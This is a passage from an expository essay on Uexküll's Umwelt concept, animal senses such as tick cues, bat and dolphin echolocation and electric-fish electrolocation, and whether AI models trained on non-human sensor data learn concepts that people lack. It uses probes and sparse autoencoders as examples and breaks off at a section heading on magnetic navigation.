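# Umwelt, animal senses and non-human concepts in AI trained on non-human data

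## Umwelt, sensory access and concepts

*Umwelt* is the ordinary German word for "environment". In biology and philosophy it means, more narrowly, the world as it exists for one kind of organism, which includes only what that organism can sense and act on. A bee and a person in the same meadow therefore live in different Umwelten. The Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave the word this sense, and researchers in animal behaviour, semiotics and robotics have used it since.

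The idea now also bears on artificial intelligence. Engineers train foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and can then be used for many tasks, on non-human data. This data comes from instruments that detect what unaided human senses cannot, and it includes images that split light into hundreds of bands, DNA sequences, measurements of debris from particle collisions and industrial sensor readings. If an animal with different senses divides the world differently, such a model might too, and it might even form concepts that no person could have. That inference has several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

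### Uexküll's tick

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll (1934) divided each Umwelt into a perception world of everything the animal perceives and an effect world of everything it brings about. His simplest example was the tick. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a twig and waits for a mammal to pass. She has no eyes, only a general sensitivity to light in her skin, and according to Uexküll she is also deaf. She can survive a long wait without food. A zoological institute in Rostock kept unfed ticks alive for eighteen years.

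The tick waits until it detects butyric acid, a smelly compound that mammals' skin glands give off. It then goes through a series of what Uexküll called functional cycles, loops in which a perceived cue triggers an action that changes or removes the cue. The acid stimulates a receptor, which sends a signal to a group of brain cells, the "perception organ". These cells activate another group, the "effect organ", and the legs let go. The tick drops onto the mammal's hair, and the touch of the hair ends the smell's effect. In Uexküll's formula, "the effect mark extinguishes the perception mark". Touch then starts another cycle, in which the tick runs about until it reaches bare skin, where warmth makes it stop running and start boring in. If it has landed on something cold, it climbs back up.

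A mammal's body has hundreds of effects on its surroundings, and Uexküll was interested in how the tick responds to only three of them. The tick does not even need blood to feed, since ticks that bored through artificial membranes drank any liquid of the right temperature. Uexküll asked, "Why these three and no others?" and looked for the answer in the tick's make-up, because the mammal's chemistry could not explain it.

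Real ticks use more than the three cues Uexküll described. In The Transmitter's *The secret sensory world of ticks*, the neuroscientist Carola Städele says that ticks can smell, touch, sense heat and also taste, which Uexküll had denied. She found that carbon dioxide makes ticks wave their forelegs, as if searching for other cues, but does not draw them towards its source. The study *Ticks home in on body heat* identifies a capsule on the forelegs as a sensor of radiant heat that ticks use to find hosts, so warmth can matter before contact as well as after it. The argument still holds, because it depends only on ticks sensing a selection of the cues around them.

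Uexküll distinguished an animal's Umwelt from its surroundings, which are everything an outside observer perceives around it, such as a twig, a clearing, or a dog with its colour and bark. The Umwelt is "only a piece cut out of its surroundings". He added that the surroundings are themselves just the human Umwelt, so the observer has no neutral view either. People do extend their Umwelt with telescopes and microphones, which he called perception tools.

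The term has an ambiguity that matters for machines. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt*, points out that Uexküll used it both for a view from outside, where a scientist works out which features of the surroundings an animal can detect and respond to, and for a view from inside, the animal's own experience. Experiments can settle the outside question. The inside one passes, in Feiten's judgement, into speculation. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016), which gives the concept a mathematical definition, starts from the outside sense: whatever in the world affects the agent and is open to its influence. That sense implies nothing about whether a machine experiences anything, and it is the one that a study of trained models can use. (Whether a model that never acts has an Umwelt at all is a fair question, since action is half of the loop.)

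Schnödl and Sprenger (2021), in *Uexküll's Surroundings*, document Uexküll's part in Nazi legal philosophy and argue that his theory cannot be separated from his politics. Feiten thinks the two are linked by Uexküll's comparison of the state to an organism, so anyone who rejects that comparison can accept the theory without the politics. Umwelt in the outside sense, as a selection of cues, does not seem to depend on the comparison.

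### From access to concepts

A system has *sensory access* to a physical quantity if differences in that quantity cause differences inside the system. This is a weak condition. Human skin reddens after exposure to ultraviolet light, so it has access to ultraviolet in this sense, even though nothing in the body uses the redness to represent the light.

A *representation* stands for something, so it can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes it from information, which is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history and is always true, whereas a representation has a function that it may fail to fulfil. Redness caused by sunlight carries information. A thermometer represents temperature, and misrepresents it if badly calibrated. But a thermometer does not sort temperatures into kinds, because it gives a different reading for each one.

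A *category* is a grouping whose members get the same treatment. The tick has one, since a dog, a deer and a hiker all make her drop. She seems to lack a *concept*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that is reusable across contexts. The tick's grouping of mammals serves a single routine, and nothing in Uexküll's account suggests that she could use it to avoid a mammal or to recognise one that had lost its smell.

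Deely (2004), in *Semiotics and Jakob von Uexküll's concept of umwelt*, sets a stricter standard. He distinguishes sensation from perception, which sorts objects into those to seek, avoid or ignore, and both from understanding, which considers an object as having a structure of its own, regardless of its use to the animal. A network could meet the survey's definition without meeting Deely's standard.

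Trained models can also make accurate predictions without learning the concepts that explain them. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on models trained to predict the orbits of planets. The predictions were accurate, but when the researchers examined what the models had learned, they found neither Newtonian mechanics nor anything like the concept of a force that acts on both planets and apples.

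### What a model has in place of a sense organ

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) extends Umwelt to artificial networks and lists architecture, training data and learning objectives among the constraints that determine it. It helps to divide training data further. A model could be trained, for example, on recordings of ultrasonic noise from factory pumps, which humans can't hear.

The data a model receives is limited first by the instrument and then by how the signal is encoded. A microphone that registers frequencies up to 100 kilohertz captures nothing above that. If the signal is then encoded as the loudness of each frequency band in every hundredth of a second, the order of two clicks within one such slice is permanently lost. Instrument and encoding together define a *modality*, a kind of sensing or data, so the same microphone with a different encoding gives the model a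 different modality.

Data selection can matter as much. If most of the worn pumps in the archive come from one factory, the echo from that factory's walls becomes a sign of wear in the data. The training objective also determines which differences the model keeps. A model trained to predict the next slice of sound benefits from tracking the echo, while one trained to forecast breakdowns across many factories does better to ignore it. Evolution determined which cues the tick uses, whereas people determined much of what the pump model uses. Non-human data can contain many human distinctions, such as "breakdown", a maintenance engineer's category that was in the data before training began.

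### Looking inside

The model turns each recording into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If pump A has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), pump B (0.8, 0.2) and pump C (0.1, 0.9), then A and B are about 0.14 apart, and A and C about 1.13. The model represents A and B as similar, but we can't tell from these numbers in what respect.

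A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property from another model's embeddings. For example, an engineer takes a thousand pump recordings, labels each pump's bearing as worn or in good condition, and fits a weighted sum of the embedding's entries that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on other pumps, the embeddings contain information about wear. This does not show whether the large model uses that information. Barez and colleagues stress that a plain probe shows only what one can decode, and that a causal claim requires changing the embedding and observing the effect on the output. The more important limit here is that someone has to choose the property beforehand, so a probe finds only categories that people already have.

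The usual score for such a test is the *AUC*, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two worn pumps get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The worn pump scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a worn and a sound pump, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier can get a high AUC by using an irrelevant cue, such as the factory echo.

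A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each embedding as a few active "features" drawn from a large learned set. If h is the embedding, the SAE looks for a dictionary D and a list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, such that h ≈ Dz. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. An embedding of 512 numbers might get a dictionary of 4,096 features, with some thirty active on any one recording. The engineer then collects the recordings on which a feature is strongest, slows them down and listens. One feature may turn out to mark pumps that are sucking in air. Another may pick out recordings with nothing in common that she can name.

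That nameless feature is interesting, but it may be an artefact of the SAE. Barez and colleagues list ways that SAEs go wrong. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the features may rarely or never activate. Several features can duplicate one another, a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set of features.

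### Three grades of claim

The claim that a system senses or knows something people do not can mean at least three things of very different strength.

*New access* means that a system can tell apart inputs that unaided humans cannot. To test for it, researchers give people and the system the same pairs of inputs, using fresh data and removing side cues such as the factory echo. The test establishes new access if people score at chance and the system scores well above it. Even a simple instrument such as a Geiger counter meets this standard.

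*New category* means that a system groups things, and uses the grouping, in a way that no human sense or science yet does. A category stops being new in this sense once a science adopts it. This claim needs broader evidence. The grouping should appear again in new data and in retrained models, because otherwise it may be an accident of one training run. Altering it inside the model should change the output in the expected way, though this evidence is imperfect because an intervention can disturb other features at the same time. Specialists should also have tried and failed to match the grouping to a known variable.

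An *untranslatable concept* is a grouping that people could not state or learn even with instruments, mathematics and time. It must meet every requirement for a new category, but it also involves a claim of impossibility, which no number of failed attempts can prove. Long failure by capable people would be some evidence for that claim. An argument that identified what human learners lack, and why no instrument or notation could make up for it, would be stronger evidence. The claim would be refuted if even one person learned the grouping.

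Weaker findings can be mistaken for this last grade. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts in networks that humans lack the words to describe, but people can coin new words. Uexküll's claim that each Umwelt is closed to outsiders is about experience. A zoologist can know exactly which compound makes a tick let go without knowing what the smell is like for the tick, if it is like anything. Deely, following Thomas Aquinas, would leave the grade empty, because he holds that the world contains many unknowns but nothing unknowable in principle. This is a philosophical commitment that no experiment on a network has so far supported or counted against.

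### Why the answer matters in practice

Some researchers hope to learn from a model's internals instead of letting it act. In this approach, called "microscope AI", people train a network on a large amount of data, study what it has learned, and make the decisions themselves. Hubinger (2020) compares it with other plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the same procedure as a tool for science and notes that few scientists have the mix of skills to use it. The approach works only if people can understand what they find. In *Glyph* (2026), a system for discovery from clinical data, 88.6% of the tested concepts learned from radiology reports counted as interpretable, meaning that a description of the concept was enough to tell cases apart with at least 75% accuracy. This early result looks encouraging,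 but radiologists wrote those reports in their own vocabulary, so it is little evidence about data that people haven't already described. A feature that people understand may also mislead them. Posner and colleagues write that interpretability interprets "the model, not the world", and someone who reads a feature correctly may have learned only about a shortcut the model uses.

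## What echolocating bats and dolphins represent

Echolocation means locating and identifying things by making sounds and listening to the echoes. More than a thousand species of bats do it, and so do dolphins. Most of their calls are too high-pitched for people to hear, so echolocation easily reaches the grade of new access. It is harder to say whether sonar also leads an animal to group things in ways no person would. Bats and dolphins are useful for studying this question because researchers have fooled sonar with metal plates, changed the speed of sound, and tested whether an animal recognises by sight an object it has perceived only through echoes.

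### What an echo contains

A bat gets distance from the time between its call and the echo. The sound has to travel to the target and back, so

delay = 2 × distance / speed of sound

Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in air at 20 °C, so the two-metre round trip to a target one metre away takes 5.8 milliseconds. Sound travels more than four times as fast in sea water, at about 1,522 metres per second (Harley and DeLong, 2008, *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin*), so a dolphin hears an echo from the same distance after 1.3 milliseconds.

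Bats compare the sound at their left and right ears to locate a target horizontally to within about 1.5 degrees, according to the review *Adaptive Echolocation and Flight Behaviors in Bats Can Inspire Technology Innovations*. To judge its height, they use the tragus, a flap of skin at the opening of the ear that changes an echo's spectrum depending on how far above or below the bat the echo comes from.

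When a bat and its target are getting closer, the echo comes back at a higher pitch than the call, by roughly 2 × closing speed × call frequency / speed of sound. A bat that calls at 60 kilohertz and approaches its target at 5 metres per second hears an echo about 1.7 kilohertz higher. Some species lower the pitch of their calls to compensate, which keeps the echoes in the narrow band where their hearing is sharpest.

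Texture is more complicated because the parts of a rough surface lie at slightly different distances, so the surface returns several overlapping echoes. If the surface has a step 1.5 millimetres deep, the echo from the bottom arrives about 8.7 microseconds after the echo from the top, and the two cancel at about 57 kilohertz, where this lag is half a cycle. The bat receives one sound with a gap in its spectrum, and the position of the gap depends on the depth of the step. This makes sonar good at distinguishing depths, but it is much worse than sight at distinguishing fine angles because sound has much longer wavelengths than light.

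### Distance or delay

In 1979 Nobuo Suga and William O'Neill described neurons in the mustached bat's auditory cortex that respond to particular delays between a call and its echo. Such a neuron responds weakly, if at all, to a call or an echo alone, but strongly to the pair when the right delay separates them. Each neuron has its own best delay, and the neurons are arranged along the cortex in order of that delay, from about 0.4 to 18 milliseconds. In air, these delays correspond to targets between 7 centimetres and 3.1 metres away.

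The bat also uses these cells. Hiroshi Riquimaroux, Stephen Gaioni and Suga (1991) trained mustached bats to detect small changes in echo delay or echo frequency, then used a drug to silence one patch of cortex at a time. When they silenced the delay-tuned area, the bats got worse at judging delay but not frequency. Silencing a frequency-tuned area made them worse at judging frequency instead. A probe on an artificial network cannot give this kind of causal evidence.

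The cells may represent distance or only time. Delay gives distance only if the speed of sound is known, and that speed differs by almost 10% between the height of summer and winter, according to Tel Aviv University's *Time Flies and So Do Bats*. A bat could learn the current speed from experience, by noticing when it reaches things. Amichai and Yovel (2021), in *Echolocating bats rely on an innate speed-of-sound reference*, tested this by raising one group of pups from birth in helium-enriched air, where sound travels faster, and another in ordinary air. Both groups then flew to a food target in each kind of air.

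In helium, both groups judged a target 1.3 metres away to be closer than it was, as the magazine Massive Science reported, and they called at the short intervals that bats use for near targets. Wild adults that the researchers caught and trained made the same mistake. If bats learned the speed of sound, the pups raised in helium should have judged distances correctly there, because they had never known anything else. If the helium made sound 15% faster, for example, the echo from 1.3 metres would return after 6.6 milliseconds instead of 7.6, and in ordinary air a delay of 6.6 milliseconds means a target at 1.13 metres.

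In remarks published in Neuroscience News' *Bats Know the Speed of Sound From Birth*, Yovel concluded that bats measure time, not distance, and that their spatial perception is "fundamentally different" from that of humans. For example, a bat perceives an insect as nine milliseconds away, not one and a half metres, according to a summary from Canadian Friends of Tel Aviv University (2021).

The experiment is good evidence that bats do not learn the speed of sound, but weaker evidence that they represent time rather than distance. A bat that works with raw delays would make the same error in helium as one that converts each delay into a distance using a speed fixed at birth. The cortical map does not distinguish between these possibilities either, because one could label its axis in milliseconds or centimetres without changing the position of any cell.

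Even if Yovel is right, the difference looks like one of units. A bat and a person would agree about which of two perches is nearer, and about how many times nearer. They would disagree only when the air changed. A perch would seem slightly closer to the bat in warm August air than in cold January air, though a tape measure would show the same distance. This error probably does the bat little harm, because it shrinks as the bat comes in to land. An error of 10% is ten centimetres at a range of one metre, but only one centimetre at a range of ten centimetres.

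### Acoustic mirrors

Lakes, ponds and rivers are the only large smooth surfaces in most natural landscapes. When a bat flies low over one, most of each call bounces forward and away, as light does off a mirror. Only the part that goes straight down comes back, so the bat hears a strong echo from below and almost nothing from ahead. Zsebok, Kroll and colleagues (2013), in *Trawling bats exploit an echo-acoustic ground effect*, describe how this also helps bats hunt, because the water reduces background echoes while making the echo from an insect on the surface stronger.

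*Ears tuned to water* (Max Planck Society, 2010) describes how Stefan Greif and Björn Siemers of the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology tested whether bats would take anything with this echo for water. In a large flight room, they laid out a smooth plate and a textured plate of the same material, either metal, wood or plastic, and watched the bats in weak red light. Bats tried to drink from the smooth plates. One species, Schreiber's bat, made up to a hundred attempts in ten minutes. Three more species also tried to drink from the smooth plates of all three materials, though some individuals tried a little less often on wood. Single bats from eleven other species tried to drink from the smooth metal plate.

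The bats kept trying to drink from the plate even when their other senses gave evidence that it wasn't water. Some landed on it by accident, took off, and tried to drink again after a few rounds of the room. When the researchers put the plate on a garden table, bats flew partly underneath it and then tried to drink from the top. Vision had some effect, since the number of attempts in ten minutes rose from 100 to 160 when the room was dark. Greif and Siemers also raised young bats taken from a cave before they could fly. These bats had never encountered a pond, yet they tried to drink from a smooth plate the first time they came across one.

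Animals in a bare room may behave oddly, so Russo, Cistrone and Jones (2012), in *Sensory Ecology of Water Detection by Bats*, ran the test outdoors. They covered cattle troughs in the Italian Apennines with clear Perspex and left open water next to it. Over six nights they counted 1,484 attempts to drink from the Perspex by 299 bats of eleven species. Black Perspex worked just as well. Barbastelle bats approached the Perspex and the water with the same calls, so they were not just inspecting something strange. However, a bat tried the Perspex only 5.4 times on average, and most gave up after fewer than ten attempts and either left or flew to the open water. A bat's first impression that the surface is water seems to be fixed, but its response can change with experience.

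Bats respond differently to a smooth surface depending on whether it is vertical or horizontal. In *Acoustic mirrors as sensory traps for bats* (2017), Greif, Zsebők and colleagues stood a smooth metal plate, 1.2 by 2 metres, against the wall of a dark flight room. Within fifteen minutes, 19 of 21 greater mouse-eared bats hit the plate at least once and none tried to drink from it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology's *Glass fronts can be acoustic illusions for bats* (2017). When the plate was on the floor, no bats collided with it and 13 tried to drink. A bat that approaches a smooth wall at an angle hears no echo from it, just as it would hear none from a hole. A strong echo comes back only when the bat is close alongside. Bats that avoided a crash had called more and spent longer in front of the plate, so they seem to have had time to pick up this echo.

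To a bat, a pond and a sheet of steel seem alike, at least at first, and so do a steel wall and an open passage, although people see them as different things. This is the best candidate in the bat literature for a category that comes from echolocation itself.

Bats treat the same plate as water when it is on the floor and as a gap when it is on the wall. The categories that guide their behaviour are therefore something like "water to drink" and "space to fly through", which people also have, rather than "acoustic mirrors". Sonar affects what bats include in these categories, so they include the plate and people don't.

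*Echo-Imaging Exploits an Environmental High-Pass Filter to Access Spatial Information*, a study of how bats perceive ripples, found that none of the bats tested detected waves up to 32 millimetres high when the crests were about 23 centimetres apart. Wind-blown ripples on a lake are usually lower and further apart, so a faintly ruffled lake is probably smooth to a bat, even though a person on the shore can see the ripples.

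Some of these groupings depend on experience. In Danilovich, Shalev and colleagues' *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus* (2020), bats flying down a corridor crashed into wide walls that returned only a weak echo, although their calls indicated that they had detected the walls. The researchers tried reflectors of various widths and materials and concluded that bats perceive an obstacle properly only when its width and echo strength go together as they do in nature, where large things usually echo loudly. Young pups did not have this restriction, and adults could learn new combinations. An adult bat's concept of an obstacle therefore partly reflects the statistics of the places it has flown in, much as a trained model's categories reflect its training data.

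### Objects that sonar and sight have in common

Dolphins can recognise by sight an object they have previously perceived only by echolocation, so sonar does not divide their world into things that only sonar can find. Adam Pack and Louis Herman tested a dolphin named Elele with shapes made of plastic pipe. For echolocation, they put a shape under water behind an opaque panel. For vision, they held one up in the air, where dolphin sonar does not work, or showed it on a television. Elele examined a shape through one sense and then had to choose the matching shape through the other. In their 1995 study, she recognised 16 shapes, in eight pairs, without training on the match. In *Dolphins can immediately recognize complex shapes across the senses*, Pack and Herman (1996) rearranged some of these shapes into 25 new pairs and counted only the first two trials with each pair. She was right on 49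 of 50 trials from echo to sight and on 44 of 50 from sight to echo, where guessing would give about 25.

Pack and Herman took this to mean that sonar gives a dolphin a rich representation of shape. Harley and DeLong are more cautious. In the later test, Elele already knew the shapes, and only the pairings were new. When she had no earlier experience of matching the objects within a single sense, she did better than chance with only two of four pairs. With two objects to choose from, a dolphin might also choose correctly from one feature, such as a particular angle or a lot of material in one place, without representing the whole shape.

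A second experiment, by Harley and two colleagues in 2003, gives good evidence against a different explanation, that dolphins only learn which echo goes with which appearance. A dolphin named Toby worked with 18 sets of three junk objects. For some pairs of objects, the researchers deliberately rewarded the wrong match. After a corkscrew, for example, Toby got a fish for choosing a plastic pumpkin. An animal that was only learning associations should have learned to choose the rewarded object. Toby chose the identical object, which earned him no fish, on 498 of 672 such trials (74%) and the rewarded one on 90 (13%).

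The match between the senses is imperfect. Over all 18 sets, Toby scored 79% from echo to sight but 65% from sight to echo, and he did best, at 93%, when both the sample and the choices were echoes. Harley and DeLong suggest that some features stand out in one sense and are faint or missing in the other. In *Echoic functional class formation by a bottlenose dolphin*, a dolphin used sonar to learn to group dissimilar targets into two classes, letters and numbers. It could not do this with the same targets by sight, and it did not carry the classes over from one sense to the other. The researchers chose the classes, so sonar did not produce these categories, but the result shows that an animal can learn a grouping in one sense without transferring it to another.

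Bats have had less testing of this kind. Danilovich and Yovel (2019), in *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, worked with Egyptian fruit bats, which have good eyes and make their clicks with the tongue. The bats learned in complete darkness to land on one of two objects, and learned to tell a smooth object from one full of holes. The researchers then turned on the lights and removed the use of echoes, and the bats still recognised the objects. The transfer they demonstrated ran from echo to sight. It also had a limit: according to the university's account, *Fruit bats can transform echoes into images* (2019), bats could tell a triangle from a cylinder only by looking, and failed in the dark. Three-dimensional shape may be something these bats get from their eyes alone, so it would be wrong to picture their sonar as a dimmer kind of seeing. (Some electric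 fish also recognise objects across senses.)

Bats also seem to represent places through both echolocation and vision. Goldshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, caught 76 Kuhl's pipistrelles, which weigh six grams, in Israel's Hula Valley, released them at points within three kilometres of the roost and tracked them with radio tags. They interfered with some bats' vision, smell and magnetic sense. With echolocation alone, 95% got home within minutes, according to the Max Planck Society's *Echolocating bats use an acoustic cognitive map for navigation* (2024). A typical bat first wandered, then abruptly flew straight towards home, as if it had worked out where it was. Bats that could also see navigated better.

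The researchers built an acoustic model of the whole valley and found that the bats kept close to features with high "echoic entropy", whose echoes are rich in information. The bats may divide up the landscape by sonar, using landmarks that a person on foot would not choose. A bat could also recognise a spot by the overall character of its echoes without representing any tree or road there. Still, the bats use the landmarks to find a roost, and their map improves when they can see, so it is open to other senses.

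Research on memory supports the same conclusion. In *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing*, fruit bats learned the position of a perch in the light, then had to find it in the dark after the researchers had moved it 15 centimetres. They landed on it in only half the trials and aimed their sonar at the new position in 5%, mostly aiming instead at the position they had learned with the help of vision.

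### Nagel and Akins

The best-known argument about bats comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), which proposed that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Nagel assumed that bats meet this condition because they are mammals. But sonar does not work like any human sense, so he saw no reason to think that it feels like anything people have felt or could imagine. Imagining that you have webbed arms and catch insects in your mouth tells you only what it would be like for *you* to behave as a bat does, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

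Nagel thought more physiology would not help, because science gets closer to the nature of things by setting aside how they appear. A Martian without eyes could fully understand lightning as an electrical discharge, since lightning has a nature apart from how it looks. But with an experience, how things seem from one point of view is the very thing to be explained, so a description that leaves it out no longer describes the experience. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true, though he did not conclude that it is false. He also concluded that there may be facts humans will never be able to grasp.

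Nagel's argument, like Uexküll's claim that each Umwelt is closed to outsiders, is about experience. It is not an argument for untranslatable concepts, though it can sound like one. Nagel himself described bat sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and someone could accept his whole argument and still believe that zoologists will one day list everything that a bat treats as water.

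Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and Nagel suggested in a footnote that a person who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. Later research has made human sonar look more capable. *Object recognition via echoes* reviews evidence that skilled clickers perceive the position and size of objects, and that they experience size constancy, meaning that an object seems to stay the same size as its distance changes.

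Kathleen Akins's reply to Nagel, "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?" (1993), objected to deciding in advance what science could never reveal about a bat, and examined the physiology to see how much it could explain. A bat's sonar reaches only a few metres, and much of the mustached bat's auditory cortex processes a few measurements that help it catch insects, such as echo delay, Doppler shift and wing flutter. Akins thought the physiology gave little support to the scene of objects that people tend to picture when they imagine sonar. A bat may be able to chase a moth by using delay and flutter to steer, without ever representing the moth as an object with a distance and beating wings. If so, it may lack the kind of point of view that Nagel took for granted, and the mystery of what it is like to be a bat would rest on a false assumption.

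The disagreement is partly about whether bats represent objects at all, which experiments can address. The metal-plate experiments support Akins, because a bat that has just stood on a plate and then tries to drink from it appears to be responding to an echo pattern, not to an object with a hardness and a taste. The fruit bat experiments count against her, because recognising by sight an object learned by echolocation is hard to explain as steering. But fruit bats have large eyes and simple clicks, while the mustached bat hunts insects with far more specialised sonar, so both sides could be right about different animals.

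### How high the case grades

Dolphins provide the clearest evidence that echolocation can detect properties that vision cannot. They can distinguish aluminium cylinders whose walls differ in thickness by less than 0.3 millimetres, a difference that is invisible from the outside.

The acoustic mirror is almost a new category. Bats of many species respond to it, including young bats with no experience of water, and changing the surface changes their behaviour as expected. Many features in sparse autoencoders lack this kind of evidence. The acoustic mirror falls short of being new because specialists easily matched it to known variables. Bats treat a surface as water if it is level and smooth compared with the wavelength of the call, and physicists understood this kind of reflection long before anyone tested it on bats. It is also unclear whether bats have a *concept* of water that they could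 use for more than drinking. Many bats hunt over water too, but the experiments with plates tested only drinking.

Nothing here supports the idea of an untranslatable concept, and one line of research counts directly against it. DeLong and two colleagues (2007) recorded echoes from objects that dolphins had learned to tell apart and slowed them down 167 times, which lowered the main frequency from about 120 kilohertz to 719 hertz, well within human hearing. People who listened to these recordings performed much as the dolphins had and could name the cues they used, mostly pitch, duration and timbre. In a related study with objects of different shapes, sizes and materials, human listeners did as well as the dolphin or better.

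A new category could still turn up in one unexplained result. DeLong and colleagues (2006) measured the echoes of objects that a dolphin had sorted, but no single feature on their list accounted for its choices and mistakes, and neither did a weighted sum of several. The dolphin was using something in the echoes that the researchers had not identified. It may be a familiar quantity missing from the list or, as Harley and DeLong think likely, a pattern across many echoes from different angles.

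## Electric fish and magnetic navigators

People can get some idea of a dolphin's sonar by listening to slowed-down echoes. But they have no organ for sensing weak electric fields, and nobody is aware of sensing the Earth's magnetic field. Some fish use electricity to find food in the dark, and turtles and birds navigate by magnetism. If a new kind of sense brings new concepts with it, these animals ought to have concepts that people lack.

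### The electric image

The elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, hunts at night for small invertebrates in the beds of muddy rivers in Central and West Africa. An organ in its tail produces short electric pulses of less than one volt, and each pulse creates an electric field around the fish. Nearby objects distort this field, and receptors in its skin detect the distortion. Biologists call this active electrolocation because the fish supplies the energy itself, as a bat does with its calls.

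*Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration* (Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera, 2023) describes how objects change the electric pulse at the fish's skin. A piece of metal draws the field lines together, which makes the pulse stronger on the patch of skin opposite it and weaker in a ring around that patch. A piece of plastic does the reverse. This pattern is called the *electric image*. It is always blurry because the fish has no lens to focus it, and the sense works only up to about one body length away.

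The fish can get distance from the blur. Strength alone would mislead it, because a small object nearby can change the pulse as much as a large one further off, but the image of the nearer object has sharper edges. The useful quantity is a ratio:

distance cue = maximum slope of the image / maximum amplitude of the image

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small cube changes the pulse by 10% at the centre of its image, and the change falls off by at most 4 percentage points per millimetre of skin. The ratio of the steepest fall-off to the peak change is 0.4. A bigger cube at the same distance might give 20% and 8 points, so the ratio is still 0.4. If the bigger cube moves away until it changes the pulse by only 10%, the steepest fall-off might be 2 points per millimetre, and the ratio drops to 0.2. For most objects the ratio depends only on distance, not on size, shape or material.

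Shape is harder, because the geometry of the field distorts the image, so its outline doesn't match the object's. Researchers have had trouble linking shape recognition to any known property of a single image. The fish seem to recognize shape by moving. They swim back and forth beside a new object, circle it and touch it with the chin, and they stop making some of these movements if an experimenter silences the electric organ. *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape* reports that fish told shapes apart very well when they had enough room, but did worse in a space too small for normal scanning.

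### Electric colour

Animals and plants change the shape of the pulse as well as its strength, because their cell membranes store electric charge, which gives living tissue *capacitance*. A rock changes only the strength. The fish's skin has one type of receptor that responds to strength and another that responds to strength and shape together, so the brain has to subtract one signal from the other to find out how the shape alone has changed.

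Gottwald, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish*, measured the changes in amplitude and waveform close to the skin of an anaesthetised fish. They divided the change in waveform by the change in amplitude and called the result *electric colour*, a term Ruben Budelli and Angel Caputi had used in 2000. For example, if a larva changes the amplitude by 10% and the waveform by 5%, its electric colour is 0.5. From further away the changes might shrink to 4% and 2%, but the ratio would still be 0.5.

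The real measurements showed much the same pattern. Size, distance and position altered the individual changes but hardly affected their ratio. Fish, electric fish, water plants and insect larvae all had different ratios. Chironomids, the midge larvae that this fish mainly eats, had a very different ratio from the other larvae.

Capacitance is often a good guide to what is alive, but not a perfect one. Gottwald and colleagues killed the fish and insects before measuring them, and the bodies still had electric colours. An electric fish presumably detects fresh tissue, and an electronic component can have the same effect.

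The researchers used such components to test whether the fish rely on electric colour. First, three fish searched a box of sand for a buried chironomid, plant stem or metal rod. They took all of the chironomids, large or small, whether buried 1 or 5 millimetres deep. As the theory predicts, they occasionally took a plant stem, but only at combinations of size and depth where the stem's ratio came close to a chironomid's.

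Then the team offered five fish tiny objects with no smell. The fish sucked in 60 to 75% of capacitors that had the electric colour of a chironomid. They took 25 to 38% of resistors whose slight capacitance matched that of the other larvae, their second choice of food. They took none of the carbon or plastic particles, which had no electric colour. They took 93 to 100% of real chironomids, so smell or some other cue probably helps. Still, the fish mistook most of the capacitors for food, roughly as thirsty bats mistake smooth metal plates for water. The fish came from the wild, so nobody knows whether they learned the preference, though they never stopped taking the fakes during the experiment.

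### Recognising by sight what the fish has learned by electricity

Elephantnose fish also have eyes adapted to dim light. In 2016 Sarah Schumacher and three colleagues published experiments testing whether the fish could recognize by sight objects they had learned with their electric sense, and vice versa. The researchers trained fish to choose between two objects, such as a sphere and a cuboid, with only one sense available, then tested them with only the other. According to the German science news service idw, the vision tests used objects with the same electrical properties as water, so the fish could see them but not detect them electrically.

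The transfer worked in both directions without further training, as *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation and Visual Sensing* also reports. Ten fish took part and behaved almost identically, according to Neuroscience News' *Small Brain*. Dolphins do something similar with sonar and sight, but fish do it without a cerebral cortex.

As with the dolphins, a fish might have succeeded by noticing a single feature, such as a flat face. Other experiments make it less likely that the fish rely on such a simple cue. *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, a review, reports that elephantnose fish that have learned a shape still recognise it when its material changes from metal to plastic or its distance changes. Metal and plastic produce opposite electric images, so these fish can't just be matching the image on their skin to one stored pattern.

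The fish also seem to treat the two senses as sources of information about the same things. Schumacher (2018), in *From Perception to Cognition*, found that they weight each sense differently depending on the situation, and that they can recognise both landmarks and small objects across senses. *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii* reports that the fish rely on the electric sense when the two conflict at short range.

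### Magnetic compass and magnetic map

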